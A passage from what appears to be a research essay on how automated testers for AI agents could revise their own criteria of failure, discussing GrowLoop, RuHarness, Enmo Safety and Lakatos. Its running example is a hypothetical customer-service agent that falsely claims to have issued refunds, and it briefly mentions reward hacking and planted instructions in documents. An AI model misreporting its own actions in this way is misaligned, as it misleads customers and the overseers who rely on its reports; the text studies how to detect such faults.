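This method does acquire specific criteria that nobody listed. People supply the templates, such as "<a> must be paired with <b>", and the assumption that common practice is correct. The checker infers specific rules from the code, such as which lock a particular variable needs, and then flags code that it would otherwise have passed.

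The method might even have caught the shop's invented refunds. In the original run, 100 of the agent's 104 claimed refunds had a matching payment. A checker with the payment records and a template that pairs claims with records could infer from this that a claimed refund should have a payment, and report the 4 exceptions.

This no longer works when the run includes old orders. Suppose the new run contains 50 genuine refunds and 2 invented ones on recent orders, and 38 invented ones on old orders.

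| Candidate rule | Times it applied | Times it held | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Lock" is paired with "unlock" | 1,000 | 999 | 10.4 |
| A claimed refund has a payment (original run) | 104 | 100 | 2.1 |
| A claimed refund has a payment (run with old orders) | 90 | 50 | −10.9 |
| A claimed refund on an old order has no payment | 38 | 38 | 2.1 |

The agent now invents refunds so often that the correct rule drops to the bottom of the ranking. The opposite rule, restricted to old orders, holds every time and scores about as well as the correct rule did in the original run. Because the agent makes this error consistently, the checker would treat it as a rule and report a real payment on an old order as the deviation.

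Engler and colleagues accept this limitation. They write that programmers are usually right, and that if they are not, "we have much bigger concerns than a few concurrency bugs". That assumption is reasonable for an operating system that thousands of people already use successfully. It is riskier for a language model, which can learn the same bad habit from thousands of training examples, as OLMo 2 did.

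Comparing several systems helps somewhat. Engler and colleagues also cross-check pieces of code that do the same job, such as the various file systems within one operating system. The shop could run its old-order conversations through a second language model. If that model tells customers that their orders are too old, the disagreement exposes the agent's habit of inventing refunds. The comparison reveals nothing if both models invent refunds, and when they disagree, somebody still has to decide which is wrong.

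## Can a tester rewrite its own criteria of failure?

People who grade a model's outputs often change their minds about what they are grading for. A programmer may write a rule, read thirty outputs, and find that the rule misses the worst of them or rejects several that are fine. If a program could revise its criteria in the same way, the shop's failure finder might start with its questions about insults and private data and later add one about invented refunds. Some recent systems do rewrite their criteria as they run. Earlier research on people helps explain why it is hard to tell whether a rewrite is an improvement.

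### Criteria drift

In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) asked nine people who build products on language models to set up an automatic evaluation of GPT-3.5-Turbo's output. The model had picked out up to three well-known people, companies or other entities from each of 100 tweets and written a sentence about each entity. Its instructions were to leave out hashtags.

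Participants had up to 40 minutes with EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria, which the user can edit. It writes several candidate checks for each criterion, either as code or as instructions for a judge model. Meanwhile, the user marks some outputs as good or bad, and EvalGen keeps the checks that agree best with those marks.

This procedure works best if users already know what they want, but most of the participants were still finding out. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria after seeing a kind of bad output they had not expected, and the same five also reinterpreted their existing criteria. Two people had required every extracted entity to be a proper noun, and at first they failed any output with an exception. After seeing more outputs, they wanted to change "all" to "most". Another participant was unsure whether the model could list "Nike" when the tweet said "#Nike", and said,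 "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

Shankar and colleagues named this criteria drift. People need criteria to grade outputs, but they work out their criteria by grading. The paper concludes that nobody can settle the criteria completely before looking at outputs. Nine volunteers and one small task are weak evidence for such a general claim, but a later study with a more systematic design also found drift.

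Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, 2026) collected people's criteria before and after they saw models' answers. They recruited five dietitians, five maths teachers and ten lay people who had used a dietitian or a tutor. Each participant read three requests to a chatbot, such as one for dietary advice for a woman with Crohn's disease, and wrote criteria for a good answer. The participant then read three models' answers to each request and revised the criteria or added new ones. Five language models did the same exercise.

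Before seeing any answers, the experts based their criteria on professional knowledge. One dietitian wanted the chatbot to recommend only cereals with less than 20% of the daily value of added sugar. Lay people cared more about clear layout and plain language, while the models' criteria mostly restated the request. After reading the answers, all three groups wrote criteria about features they had just seen, so their lists became more alike.

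The experts also added criteria in response to errors in the answers, and the lay people in response to gaps. The five language models did neither. They date from 2024 or earlier and had minimal instructions, so current models may well do better. But a failure finder would have to notice that something was wrong and then write a rule against it, as the experts did.

### Learning, or getting used to the model?

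Criteria drift may be a kind of learning. One participant in the EvalGen study chose to grade some outputs before writing any criteria and found rules that the prompt did not mention.

The change may also be a drift towards whatever the model happens to do. The task stayed the same when "all entities are proper nouns" became "most entities are proper nouns". The strict version may have been too fussy, or the two participants may have got used to the exceptions. EvalGen compares its checks with the user's marks, which move along with the criteria, so the comparison can't show which explanation is right. Several participants wanted to go back and change earlier marks, but one twice marked an output as bad only to stay consistent with earlier marks.

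This could go wrong in the shop example. An engineer starts with the criterion "everything the agent says it has done, it has done". After reading many conversations with one false claim among several true ones, the engineer relaxes this to "most of what the agent says it has done, it has done". An agent that looked up the order, updated the address and sent an email, but falsely claimed to have issued a refund, now passes because three of its four claims are true.

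Criteria can also become too narrow. An engineer who has read only conversations about returns might write a rule about refunds and miss an agent that claims to have cancelled an order. *EvalAssist* (Ashktorab, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) studied 15 practitioners who each refined criteria for a judge model over six tasks. Some made their criteria more specific and some more general, while others changed their own judgements or switched to a different judge model. The paper recommends showing users a variety of tasks to keep criteria from becoming too specific.

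Trying a revised criterion on fresh outputs is a partial check. It would show that the rule about refunds is too narrow if some of the fresh conversations were about cancellations. But it would miss the problem with the relaxed rule about claims, because the engineer would see the same mixture of true and false claims and pass them again.

### A rubric that corrects itself against experts

*GrowLoop* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a program revises a rubric for judging how human a reply seems in open-ended conversation. Experts' ratings determine whether the revision helped. How human a reply seems is not a safety question, although the rubric also checks for dangerous replies.

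GrowLoop starts from 50 conversations with four replies each. Three experts rated every reply as fatal, poor or good, and Lin and colleagues kept only the conversations where all three agreed on all four replies. If a judge model disagrees with one of these ratings, Lin and colleagues assume the rubric is at fault.

A language model reads the ratings, works out likely reasons for them and writes a rubric in two parts. The first lists six kinds of fatal problem, such as claiming to have had a human experience. The second lists 18 weighted criteria, including length and empathy, each scored from 1 to 5. A reply with a fatal problem scores zero, however good it is otherwise.

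The program then improves the rubric in rounds:

1. A judge model scores all 200 replies with the current rubric.
2. The program lists the replies on which the judge and the experts disagree.
3. A language model looks for a cause in the wording of the rubric and proposes an edit.
4. The program checks the edit and starts again, until the judge agrees with the experts on at least 90% of the fatal problems and 85% of the quality ratings.

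Several rules discourage edits that fix only one case. The program sets aside the reply that prompted the edit and keeps the edit only if it also resolves other disagreements of the same type. Every addition to the rubric requires a deletion. For the quality criteria, one model proposes the edit, another argues that it won't generalize, and a third reconciles the two positions.

In one of the 50 conversations, a user rejected the assistant's attempts to engage over five rounds. One model replied, "Understood, I'll stop. I'll just keep you company quietly." The experts gave this reply the middle rating, but the judge gave it the top one. GrowLoop traced the difference to the criterion for length, which allowed anything relevant to the topic. It rewrote the criterion and based the new version on whether the user had requested the content. Lin and colleagues then wrote a similar conversation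 in different words. The judge repeated its mistake with the old criterion and matched the human rating with the new one.

The failure test itself changed here, since the same reply received a different verdict, and a program wrote the new wording. One made-up conversation is weak evidence that such edits generalize. But over ten rounds, the edits raised the rubric's agreement with the experts on the quality ratings of the original replies from 65.4% to 86.6%.

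### Refine, add, restructure

Revising the rubric against the same 50 conversations can't reveal problems that none of them contains. GrowLoop therefore has an outer loop, which uses the rubric to guide new test conversations and the results to find where the rubric falls short. Lin and colleagues define three responses to a shortcoming, which can be illustrated with the shop example.

| Response | What prompts it | What it might look like in the shop | Does it need new human ratings? |
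|---|---|---|---|
| Refine | Judge models disagree about a criterion that already covers the problem | They differ over whether sarcasm is an insult, so the program clarifies the wording | No |
| Add | A problem recurs that no criterion covers | The agent invents refunds, so the rubric gains a criterion about claimed actions | Yes |
| Restructure | A problem falls partly under existing criteria | The agent reads out an address without checking who is asking. The rubric gains a criterion about identity checks, and the one about private data becomes narrower | Yes |

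Only restructuring changes the scope of criteria that the program had already settled. Refining a criterion rewrites the descriptions of its scores, and adding a criterion leaves the others unchanged.

People therefore still decide that a new kind of reply is bad. They rate some examples, and the program describes what the ratings have in common. This is useful because the people in the EvalGen study struggled to put it into words.

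Something must also bring the new problem to people's attention. GrowLoop bases its test conversations partly on 1,767 real ones, so it can produce problems that the rubric doesn't mention, but recognizing them is harder. If the shop's judge models all passed the invented refunds, they wouldn't disagree, and it isn't clear what would trigger a request for new ratings.

The published tests cover one pass through the outer loop. The program settled its rubric and used it to write new conversations, but Lin and colleagues had not yet fed newly rated conversations back in to start a second pass. The evidence therefore covers only refining, and adding and restructuring are still designs. They say that this work continues in their deployed product and that their next milestone is at least three passes in one domain.

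### How well did GrowLoop's rubric do?

With the final rubric, the judge model Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview agreed with the experts on 86.0% of the 200 original replies. Claude Opus 4.6 agreed on 83.6%, so the rubric does not depend heavily on one judge. But GrowLoop had revised the rubric using these same replies, and Lin and colleagues do not report agreement on new ones.

Instead, Lin and colleagues compared GrowLoop with nine other methods on new conversations. GrowLoop had written 500, and the experts rated 712 replies from 178 of them. All three agreed on only 364 replies (51.1%). Lin and colleagues think much of the disagreement is legitimate, because one person may find a short reply cold while another finds it tactful. They treat the agreed ratings as correct and require only a reasonable verdict on the rest.

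The agreed ratings gave 355 pairs of replies to the same conversation. For each pair, a method had to pick the better reply or call a tie. GrowLoop matched the experts on 78% of pairs. The next-best method, ICAI, which had extracted its rules from the same original ratings, matched them on 58%. On pairs where the experts preferred one reply, GrowLoop scored 87% and ICAI 85%, with half credit for calling a tie. Most of GrowLoop's advantage therefore comes from identifying ties.

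GrowLoop's rubric also guided the writing of these conversations, so they probably favour situations the rubric covers. A fairer test would use conversations from another source.

In one of the replies on which the experts disagreed, the assistant offered a medical diagnosis and discouraged the user from seeing a doctor. All three experts rated the reply acceptable or good, but the judge using GrowLoop's rubric flagged the assistant as overstepping its role. Ideally, a failure finder would raise such objections. But if the reply had been in the original set and all three experts had rated it good, GrowLoop would have counted the objection as an error and tried to edit the rubric to remove it.

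GrowLoop also revises its test conversations, using a different standard. Lin and colleagues took four models ranked by ability on public benchmarks, from Claude Opus 4.7 down to a small Qwen model. The program replaced conversations until the rubric's scores matched that ranking consistently enough, which took five rounds.

Ranking models by general ability would be a risky standard for a failure finder. The program tends to replace conversations in which the strongest model does worse than the weakest, because they count against the test set. If only a capable model can invent a refund with a convincing reference number, the conversations that reveal this fault would be among the first replaced.

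### Criteria with a life cycle

In *When the Critic Falls Behind*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) judge criteria by whether an AI agent completes its task. Their system, RuHarness, leaves the model unchanged and improves the agent's harness, the software around the model that includes its instructions, tools, memory and stopping rules. A pass or fail does not explain what went wrong, so RuHarness writes criteria to diagnose failures.

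In each round, the agent attempts a set of tasks. A language model writes a factual report on each failed run, recording where progress stopped and what else the agent could have done. It then reads these reports alongside reports on successful runs and proposes new criteria. Each criterion is one sentence about something observable, for example that the agent inspects its output before declaring the task complete. The model's instructions also list failures that no existing criterion explains, to direct it to gaps in the criteria.

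A judge model then marks each run as satisfying the criterion, violating it or falling outside it. The judge isn't given the run's outcome, so it can't simply mark failed runs as violations.

A new criterion has to pass an admission check. RuHarness rejects it if more than 80% of runs fall outside it, if no failed run violates it, or if more than 90% of both all runs and successful runs violate it. A criterion that passes goes through up to four states:

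- On probation, it has no influence on the harness. It becomes active once runs that violate it fail more often than the other runs it applies to.
- While active, it competes to guide the next changes to the harness.
- It becomes dormant if violations stay below 5% for three rounds, and active again if they return to 15%.
- RuHarness retires it for good if it predicts failure too weakly for three rounds, stays dormant for four, or spends four on probation without a violation.

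In one series of office tasks, an early criterion required the agent to run the scripts it had written. By the fourth round, the agent also had to confirm that the output file existed under the right name. By the eighth, it had to check that its reference files existed before reading them.

RuHarness ranks active criteria by a score that Chen and colleagues call diagnostic utility. With the weights they used, it is:

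U = D + 0.5C + P + 0.5N − 0.5R

- D, for discrimination, is the share of failed runs that violate the criterion minus the share of successful runs that do, counting only runs to which it applies.
- C, for coverage, is the share of all failed runs that violate it.
- P, for predictive validity, is the failure rate among runs that violate it minus the failure rate among all runs to which it applies.
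- N, for novelty, is the share of failed runs that violate this criterion and no other.
- R, for redundancy, is the largest overlap with another criterion. The overlap is the number of runs that violate both, divided by the number that violate at least one.

Suppose the shop uses RuHarness on its customer-service agent and counts a conversation as a success if the customer says the problem is solved. Of 100 conversations, 60 succeed and 40 fail. One criterion requires the agent to ask for the order number before it answers. The criterion applies to 30 of the failures, 24 of which violate it, and to 50 of the successes, 10 of which violate it.

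D is 24/30 − 10/50, or 0.60. C is 24/40, also 0.60. P is 24/34 − 30/80, or about 0.33. If 8 failures violate only this criterion, N is 8/40, or 0.20. If the criterion's largest overlap with another is 0.30, the total is 0.60 + 0.30 + 0.33 + 0.10 − 0.15, or about 1.18.

A criterion can score well by luck when it applies to only a few runs. RuHarness therefore estimates a range of plausible values for each criterion's score and ranks the criteria by the 20th percentile of that range. It gives the top ten to a language model, which proposes up to three changes to the harness. RuHarness tests these changes on separate validation tasks and adopts the best one only if it improves the success rate by more than five percentage points.

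### Does revising the criteria help?

Chen and colleagues tested the resulting agents on new tasks in five fields, including software engineering and mathematics.

| Agent's success rate on new tasks | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | GLM-4.7-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Original harness | 44.2% | 24.5% |
| Best competing method | 49.2% | 32.7% |
| RuHarness | 53.7% | 38.0% |

The best competing method differed between the models. Each field had only 36 to 100 test tasks, so some of the differences could be due to chance. Chen and colleagues repeated the comparison three times for one field per model, and RuHarness still led on average for both models.

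The best evidence that revision matters comes from a version with a frozen rubric, which kept its initial criteria but was otherwise the same. With Qwen, it reached 44.4%, about the same as the original harness and slightly below the 45.8% of a version with no rubric. Chen and colleagues explain that a frozen rubric keeps directing attention to the first weaknesses after the harness has fixed them. In the office tasks, it also accounted for fewer and fewer of the remaining failures as the rounds went on.

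The small models in these tests also wrote and judged their own criteria, so a stronger model might do better in that role.

### Harms that do not affect success

RuHarness never changes what counts as completing a task. That is sensible for coding and mathematics, because each benchmark comes with a reliable way to check answers. The same design would miss some serious faults in the shop. The table below adds two criteria to the earlier example.

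| Criterion | Failed runs that violate it | Successful runs that violate it | D | P | Becomes active? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent asks for the order number before it answers | 24 of 30 | 10 of 50 | 0.60 | 0.33 | Yes |
| The agent checks the customer's identity before it reads out an address | 10 of 20 | 15 of 30 | 0 | 0 | No |
| The agent checks the payment records before it says it has issued a refund | 2 of 10 | 18 of 30 | −0.40 | −0.15 | No |

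The agent reads out addresses without an identity check in a quarter of all conversations. Customers don't notice, so this is equally common in successful and failed conversations. The criterion that forbids it passes the admission check, which rejects only criteria that nearly every run violates. But its P is zero, so it stays on probation and never influences the harness. If chance produced 11 violations among the failures and 14 among the successes, P would rise to 0.04 and the criterion would become active. RuHarness would then retire it if P stayed below 0.10 for three rounds.

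The refund criterion does even worse, because conversations with an unchecked claim succeed more often than the rest. Customers are pleased to hear a refund is on its way, so they say the problem is solved. RuHarness might not propose the criterion at all, because it tells the language model to discard any that successful runs also violate. If a change to the harness made the agent promise more refunds without issuing them, the success rate on the validation tasks could rise, and RuHarness would then adopt the change.

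Suppose the shop now counts a conversation as a success only if every claimed refund has a payment, and suppose none of the 18 unchecked refunds among the successes had one. Those 18 conversations become failures. P for the refund criterion rises from −0.15 to 0.30 and D from −0.40 to 0.71, so RuHarness would activate the criterion immediately. But the engineer has to change the definition of success, because RuHarness treats task success as given.

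RuHarness therefore revises its descriptions of behaviour but not its failure test, so adding criteria never turns a successful run into a failure.

### Rubrics that change during training

Developers also revise rubrics while they train a model. In reinforcement learning, the model learns to produce answers that score well, and the score can come from a rubric. Once the model satisfies nearly every criterion, the rubric no longer separates good answers from better ones.

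Some methods therefore generate new criteria during training. Lin and colleagues describe one kind that derives the criteria from comparisons with a control model's answers, and another that alternates between training the rubric writer and training the judge. Chen and colleagues cite three 2026 systems, EvoLM, EvoRubrics and DynamicRubric, in which the criteria and the model develop together.

Lin and colleagues object that the methods they describe assume somebody has already defined the evaluation target. These methods search for better ways to measure a known goal, much as RuHarness does with task success.

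Training also adds the risk of reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit flaws in its scoring. Lin and colleagues hope a rubric that keeps changing would expose some of these tricks, but they call the full problem an open question. A failure finder that tests a finished model avoids part of this risk because that model isn't learning from the verdicts.

### Lists of harms

Safety testers usually work from a list of harms, so revising the failure test may mean adding a category to the list. *Enmo Safety* (Khan, Kumar K. S. and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that updates its own safety rules within such a list. Enmo Safety is a harness that protects a chat model. It is not a tester, but it has to recognize harmful requests, and it learns from failures.

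The harness uses keyword patterns to sort requests into ten harm categories and adds safety instructions for the matching category. After each round of tests, a language model reads up to eight failures and proposes a single update from seven permitted kinds. The model can add patterns to an existing category but cannot create a new one. The program keeps an update only if, on a separate set of prompts, it reduces unsafe replies or refusals of harmless requests without increasing unsafe replies at all or refusals by much.

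There are good reasons for limits like these. In the first series of rounds, the program blocked four proposed clauses because they contained phrases that would weaken safety in general.

Both updates that survived that series were aimed at unnecessary refusals, but only the first reduced refusals on the separate set of prompts. That update added an instruction not to refuse requests outside the listed harm categories on general legal or terms-of-service grounds. This makes the list more important, because the model used to rely on its own judgement for unlisted harms, and the instructions now discourage it from refusing on some of the grounds it might have used.

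The harness had learned these rules on Claude Haiku 4.5. When Khan and colleagues moved it to GPT-5.3-Codex, harmful requests succeeded 10.7% of the time, compared with 1.3% without the harness. There were only 150 test items in all, so the difference could be due to chance. But the success rate rose on every benchmark of harmful requests, and Khan and colleagues concluded that clauses meant to reduce refusals act as permissions.

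Khan and colleagues then revised the list themselves. After reading the failures, they added a category for unlicensed professional advice. Later they found a fault in the judge model's rule for planted instructions, which are commands an attacker hides in a document. If the protected model mentioned such a command when summarizing the document, the judge counted this as obeying it. They corrected the rule and warned that results from before and after the correction are not comparable.

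In the terms of the four grades of change, the three systems compare as follows.

| System | What the program changed in the published tests | What decided whether to keep a change | What the program could not revise |
|---|---|---|---|
| GrowLoop | Its failure test, by rewording criteria | Agreement with experts' unanimous ratings | The ratings, and so the standard for judging the rubric |
| RuHarness | Its descriptions of behaviour | How well violations predict that a task will fail, for each criterion | What counts as completing a task |
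| Enmo Safety | The instructions to the model it protects | Unsafe replies and refusals of harmless requests | The list of harm categories and the judge's rule |

GrowLoop comes closest to rewriting its own criteria for failure, because its edits change the verdicts on old replies. Its edits would still depend on what the shop's raters can see. If three experts read only the conversations, they would probably rate a polite reply with an invented refund as good, and GrowLoop would work towards a rubric that matches their ratings. If they also saw the payment records for each conversation, they could rate the invented refunds as fatal, and GrowLoop might then add the missing criterion.

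## What would a tester need in order to revise its failure concept?

GrowLoop needs experts' ratings before it can reword a rubric, and RuHarness needs someone to define success before it can write criteria. Neither could, on its own, derive a criterion against invented refunds from a polite reply that contains one. To revise its failure concept without this help, a tester would need a concept it can edit, a sign that the concept is missing something, a way to propose a replacement, and a way to apply the replacement to old results.

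### A concept that the tester can edit

Wiggins holds that a creator can transform its rules only if it is aware of them. He adds that people usually cite self-awareness as the difference between an artist and a craftsperson, though he doesn't discuss whether they are right.

Evolution is a counterexample because it produces useful changes without awareness of any rule. Mutations alter a genome at random, and selection keeps the changes that help. The psychologist Donald Campbell argued in 1960 that human creative thought also works by blind variation and selective retention. Boden's image-evolving programs change their own rules at random too. Wiggins would call a lucky result "serendipitous" rather than transformational, but the distinction doesn't matter to a shop that wants to catch invented refunds.

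The number of possible rules limits blind variation in practice. Suppose every criterion must have the form "if the agent claims <action>, there must be an entry in <record>". With 12 actions and 25 kinds of record, there are 300 possible criteria, and a program can try them all on its stored conversations. If a criterion can be any string of fifteen words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are 10^60 possibilities, and random changes will almost never produce a useful one. Blind search therefore works best after someone has supplied a small language of rules, as Engler and colleagues did with their templates. A language model can write criteria freely without much blind search, because it has learned from human writing what sensible criteria look like.

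The tester doesn't seem to need awareness in any rich sense, but the form in which it stores its concept still matters. If the failure test is a neural network that outputs a score, a program can retrain it without being able to read it. The engineer then has trouble finding out what changed, such as whether the network now penalizes false claims about refunds or just the word "refund". If the concept is a written rubric, the engineer can compare the old and new versions and see the added sentence. That sentence is not the whole concept, because a judge model also relies on an idea of failure from its training, but a person or program can read it, dispute it and remove it.

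### A sign that something is missing

The shop's failure test passes both good conversations and conversations with faults it doesn't cover. A tester can't tell the two apart from the test's verdicts, so it needs other evidence that the test is missing faults.

Surprise is one possible signal that a tester should revise its failure concept. Grace and Maher (2015), in *Specific curiosity as a cause and consequence of transformational creativity*, ask when a creative program should decide to change its own search. They extend Wiggins's framework by turning the rules of a space into expectations. Their program would estimate how likely any possible idea is to turn up, and how confident it is in that estimate. When an unlikely idea turns up, Grace and Maher count it as surprise if the program had been confident, because an expectation has failed. If the program had little confidence, it lacked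 knowledge and should learn.

Their example is an imaginary program that invents recipes. Early on, it comes across a slow-cooked dish that takes eight hours. It has seen too few recipes to predict cooking times with confidence, so it widens the range of times it expects. Later, after learning mostly from Western recipes, it predicts with high confidence that ginger will appear in baking, alongside butter, sugar and flour. A recipe for ginger-and-soy chicken is then a surprise.

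A surprise can trigger what the psychologist Daniel Berlyne called specific curiosity, a search for particular missing knowledge rather than for anything new. The program identifies the rules behind its mistaken prediction and temporarily searches for other ideas that break the same rules. If chicken paprikash surprises the program by combining curry-like spices with a sauce thickened with flour and fat, the program might next try chocolate in such a sauce, or bake a curry into a pie.

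Grace and Maher had not built this program. They drew the idea partly from a study of architects, who kept noticing things in their sketches that they had not intended. These discoveries often led the architects to reformulate the task, which led to more discoveries. The study supports specific curiosity as a description of human designers, but provides little evidence of how well the idea would work in software.

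In the shop, the relevant expectation is that a payment follows when the agent says it has issued a refund. A payment followed 100 of the 104 claimed refunds in the original run, so the probability of a missing payment is about 4%. A standard measure of surprise is −log₂(p), where p is the probability of what happened, which gives 4.7 bits for a missing payment. After the engineer adds old orders, 40 of 90 claimed refunds have no payment, and the surprise falls to 1.2 bits, hardly more than the 1 bit for a coin landing tails.

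In Grace and Maher's design, learning raises the estimated likelihood of whatever the program has observed. The agent's faults therefore become less surprising to a program that keeps learning from the agent, so a failure finder would have to log each surprise before updating its expectations.

The tester would also need information that it did not use to create the test. Grace and Maher propose that a program can be surprised by its own work if it turns each idea into a finished product and then perceives that product afresh, including details that played no part in making it. For the shop, the payment records provide this information.

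However, a surprising idea isn't necessarily a good one. In the recipe example, its quality still depends on users' ratings. Specific curiosity would give the shop many conversations with missing payments, but wouldn't establish whether those conversations were failures.

Disagreement between judge models is another possible sign. Wiggins observes that if creators start from the same rules and only some adopt a change, they must be using different standards of value. When two judges give one conversation different verdicts, they may likewise be applying different ideas of failure. The disagreement may also come from different information, which can be just as useful. A judge with the payment records would disagree with one without them about all 4 invented refunds. Some disagreements are only noise, since a single judge can give the same transcript two different scores.

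Complaints and incidents come from outside the tester. Suppose the shop's agent has 30,000 real conversations a month and, at the rate in the earlier example, invents 100 refunds. If one in ten of those customers complains, the shop receives 10 complaints. These would be only 2.5% of 400 complaints of all kinds, but the customers explain what went wrong, so the shop can file them under "refund not received". If that category contains 50 complaints, most of them about slow banks, the invented refunds account for a fifth. But complaints may arrive weeks after the conversations, and simulated customers never complain. Customers also can't complain about harms they don't notice, such as the agent reading out their address to a stranger.

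RuHarness's search for unexplained failures helps only once something else has marked a run as failed, so it would miss an invented refund that leaves the customer happy.

### Why oddness is not enough

Many testers can already measure novelty, but real failures are usually a small minority of unusual transcripts. Novelty alone is therefore a poor way to choose which transcripts to send to people.

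Suppose a novelty detector flags 2% of 10,000 transcripts as odd. Somebody reads all 200 and finds 6 real failures. The detector's precision, the share of flagged cases that are real failures, is 3%. At ten minutes per transcript, the review takes about 33 hours, or more than five and a half hours per failure.

Whether this is a good result depends on how many failures the 10,000 transcripts contain.

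| Failures in all 10,000 transcripts | Failures expected in 200 transcripts picked at random | Failures among the 200 odd transcripts | Share of all failures that the detector missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.12 | 6 | 0% |
| 60 | 1.2 | 6 | 90% |
| 300 | 6 | 6 | 98% |

If there are 300 failures, the engineer could have done just as well by picking transcripts at random. The engineer can't tell from the odd transcripts alone which row applies, so a random sample is worth reading too.

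Even in the best case, with only 6 failures in all, a low error rate produces a lot of wasted reading. The detector wrongly flags 194 of the 9,994 harmless transcripts (1.9%). For half of its flags to be real, it would have to still catch all 6 failures while wrongly flagging only 6 harmless transcripts (0.06%), less than a thirtieth as many as it does now.

Rerunning each odd test is one way to remove flukes before a person reads anything. Suppose the program repeats every flagged test 20 times and drops those in which the odd behaviour never recurs. A fault that appears in 38% of repeats will almost certainly be kept, but one that appears in 2% of repeats has only a 33% chance of being kept (1 − 0.98^20). Harmless habits will also get through, since an agent that answers rhyming customers in rhyme will probably do it every time.

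A second signal may help more. Suppose the agent contradicts the shop's records in 15 of the 200 odd transcripts, and those 15 include 5 of the 6 real failures. Reading them takes two and a half hours, and a third of them are failures. The tester would miss the sixth failure, which left no trace in the records.

Novelty detection can also miss a fault completely. Customer-service agents routinely say "I have issued your refund", so a detector that reads only the conversation is unlikely to flag the sentence when it is false.

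### What to do with a counterexample

Once somebody accepts that an invented refund is a problem, the tester needs a new concept that covers it. The philosopher Imre Lakatos studied a similar situation in mathematics in *Proofs and Refutations* (1976), a dialogue in which a class discusses Euler's formula for polyhedra (solids with flat faces). According to the formula, the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces is always 2. For a cube, this is 8 − 12 + 6 = 2.

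Then a student suggests a cube with a smaller cube-shaped hole inside it. It has 16 corners, 24 edges and 12 faces, so V − E + F is 4 instead of 2. The class has to decide what to do about the formula, the proof or the meaning of "polyhedron". *Mathematical practice, crowdsourcing, and social machines* (2013) lists six methods that Lakatos identified: surrender, monster-barring, exception-barring, monster-adjusting, lemma-incorporation, and proofs and refutations. Lakatos also discusses concept-stretching, in which a term comes to cover cases that nobody originally had in mind.

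The shop's failure test also implies the conjecture that the agent has treated the customer acceptably whenever a conversation passes both questions. The invented refund is a counterexample.

| Response | For Euler's formula | For the shop's failure test | Does the failure test change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrender | The formula is false | Stop relying on the test and read conversations by hand | The shop gives it up |
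| Monster-barring | A cube with a hole inside is not a real polyhedron | An invented refund is a bookkeeping error, not a customer-service failure | No |
| Monster-adjusting | Count the faces of the awkward solid differently | "I have issued your refund" really means "I have requested it" | No |
| Exception-barring | The formula holds for polyhedra without holes | The test is reliable except in conversations about refunds | No, but the shop claims less for it |
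| Lemma-incorporation | The formula holds for polyhedra that satisfy every step of the proof | A conversation is acceptable if it passes both questions and the agent's claims about its own actions are true | Yes, it gains a question |
| Concept-stretching | "Polyhedron" also covers solids with tunnels, which need a more general formula | "Failure" also covers leaving a customer with any false belief about an order | Yes, and more widely |

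Monster-barring and exception-barring can look alike because both set the awkward case aside. *Justifying Definitions in Mathematics* (2013) explains that monster-barring denies the case is a counterexample, whereas exception-barring admits that it is one and restricts the conjecture. In the shop, exception-barring would at least leave a written warning that nobody is checking refunds.

Lakatos disliked monster-barring and wanted people to "treat counterexamples with more respect". *Mathematical Monsters* (2019) compares monster-barring to the "no true Scotsman" move, in which someone defends a claim about all Scotsmen by declaring that any exceptions are not true Scotsmen. An automated tester could easily make the same move. If it chooses the revision that changes the fewest old verdicts, it will always choose monster-barring, which changes none.

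Sometimes, though, the engineer should throw the case out and fix the simulation. For example, if the simulated payment system crashed during a test, the agent may have issued the refund correctly and the record may have vanished.

Lemma-incorporation is the most useful response here, but it requires a proof to examine. The proof that Lakatos's class discusses begins by removing one face and stretching the rest of the surface flat. This fails for the cube with a hole, because the surface of the hole is separate from the outer surface. The counterexample therefore shows which step to turn into a condition. *Justifying Definitions in Mathematics* agrees with Lakatos that definitions that come from a proof are better than ones that ignore how people prove the conjecture.

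Testers rarely come with even a rough proof that their failure concept covers every harm. The shop's engineer could write one: the agent can harm a customer only through what it does or what it says, the payment system prevents harmful actions, and words can do harm only by insulting the customer or disclosing private data. The invented refund is a counterexample to the last step, because a false promise of money is neither an insult nor a disclosure. If the argument is written out, a person or a language model can find the faulty step and repair it, instead of having to choose among the many lessons that one bad conversation could suggest.

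### Programs that use Lakatos's methods

In the early 2000s, Simon Colton and Alison Pease turned some of these responses into a program called TM, which repairs false mathematical statements. TM first generates examples that fit a statement and counterexamples to it. Colton's earlier program HR then invents concepts that separate the two groups, and TM uses them to restrict the statement. Finally, an automated theorem prover tries to prove the restricted statement. TM produced meaningful repairs for 81 of 98 false statements from a standard library of problems.

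A repair of this type might start from the false statement that all groups are commutative. (A group is a set with an operation that combines two elements, and it is commutative if their order doesn't matter.) Restricting the statement to groups in which every element is its own inverse makes it true.

Pease, Colton and colleagues also built a system in which several copies of HR act as students and another program acts as the teacher. The students start with different examples, so one may have a counterexample to another's conjecture. A judge with payment records has the same advantage over a judge without them.

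*Trial and error mathematics* (2018) describes another automated version, which treats the discussion as a game. Among other moves, players can raise a counterexample, bar a monster or exclude single cases. They can also swap roles, so a player who proposes a conjecture may later attack someone else's. The game has no strict rules, so exceptions can overturn its inferences. In a failure finder, one language model could propose a criterion, another could look for a conversation that the criterion misjudges, and the two could then swap roles.

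These programs are good evidence that software can generate new concepts from counterexamples. But TM used a theorem prover to confirm its repairs, and in mathematics it is usually clear whether a count of edges is correct. A tester revising a rule about how an agent should treat customers has neither a prover nor such clear answers.

### One revision from start to finish

In the shop's original run of 600 conversations, which used the two-question failure test, the engineer has now connected the payment records. The failure finder has learned to expect a payment after each claimed refund and has set aside the 2% of conversations that look most unusual.

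The failure finder lists 16 conversations. Twelve are odd but harmless, including the one with a customer who complains in rhyme. The other 4 involve claimed refunds without a payment.

It then runs 200 more conversations about returns to follow up on the missing payments, as a tester with specific curiosity would. If the input description includes the age of the order, about 40 payments are missing, nearly all for old orders, as in the earlier example. Otherwise, about 4 are missing, with no clue to the cause.

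The engineer reads five of the cases and decides that they are failures. A language model next drafts three possible criteria:

- The agent claimed a refund for which there is no payment.
- The agent claimed to have carried out an action that it did not carry out.
- The agent told the customer something false.

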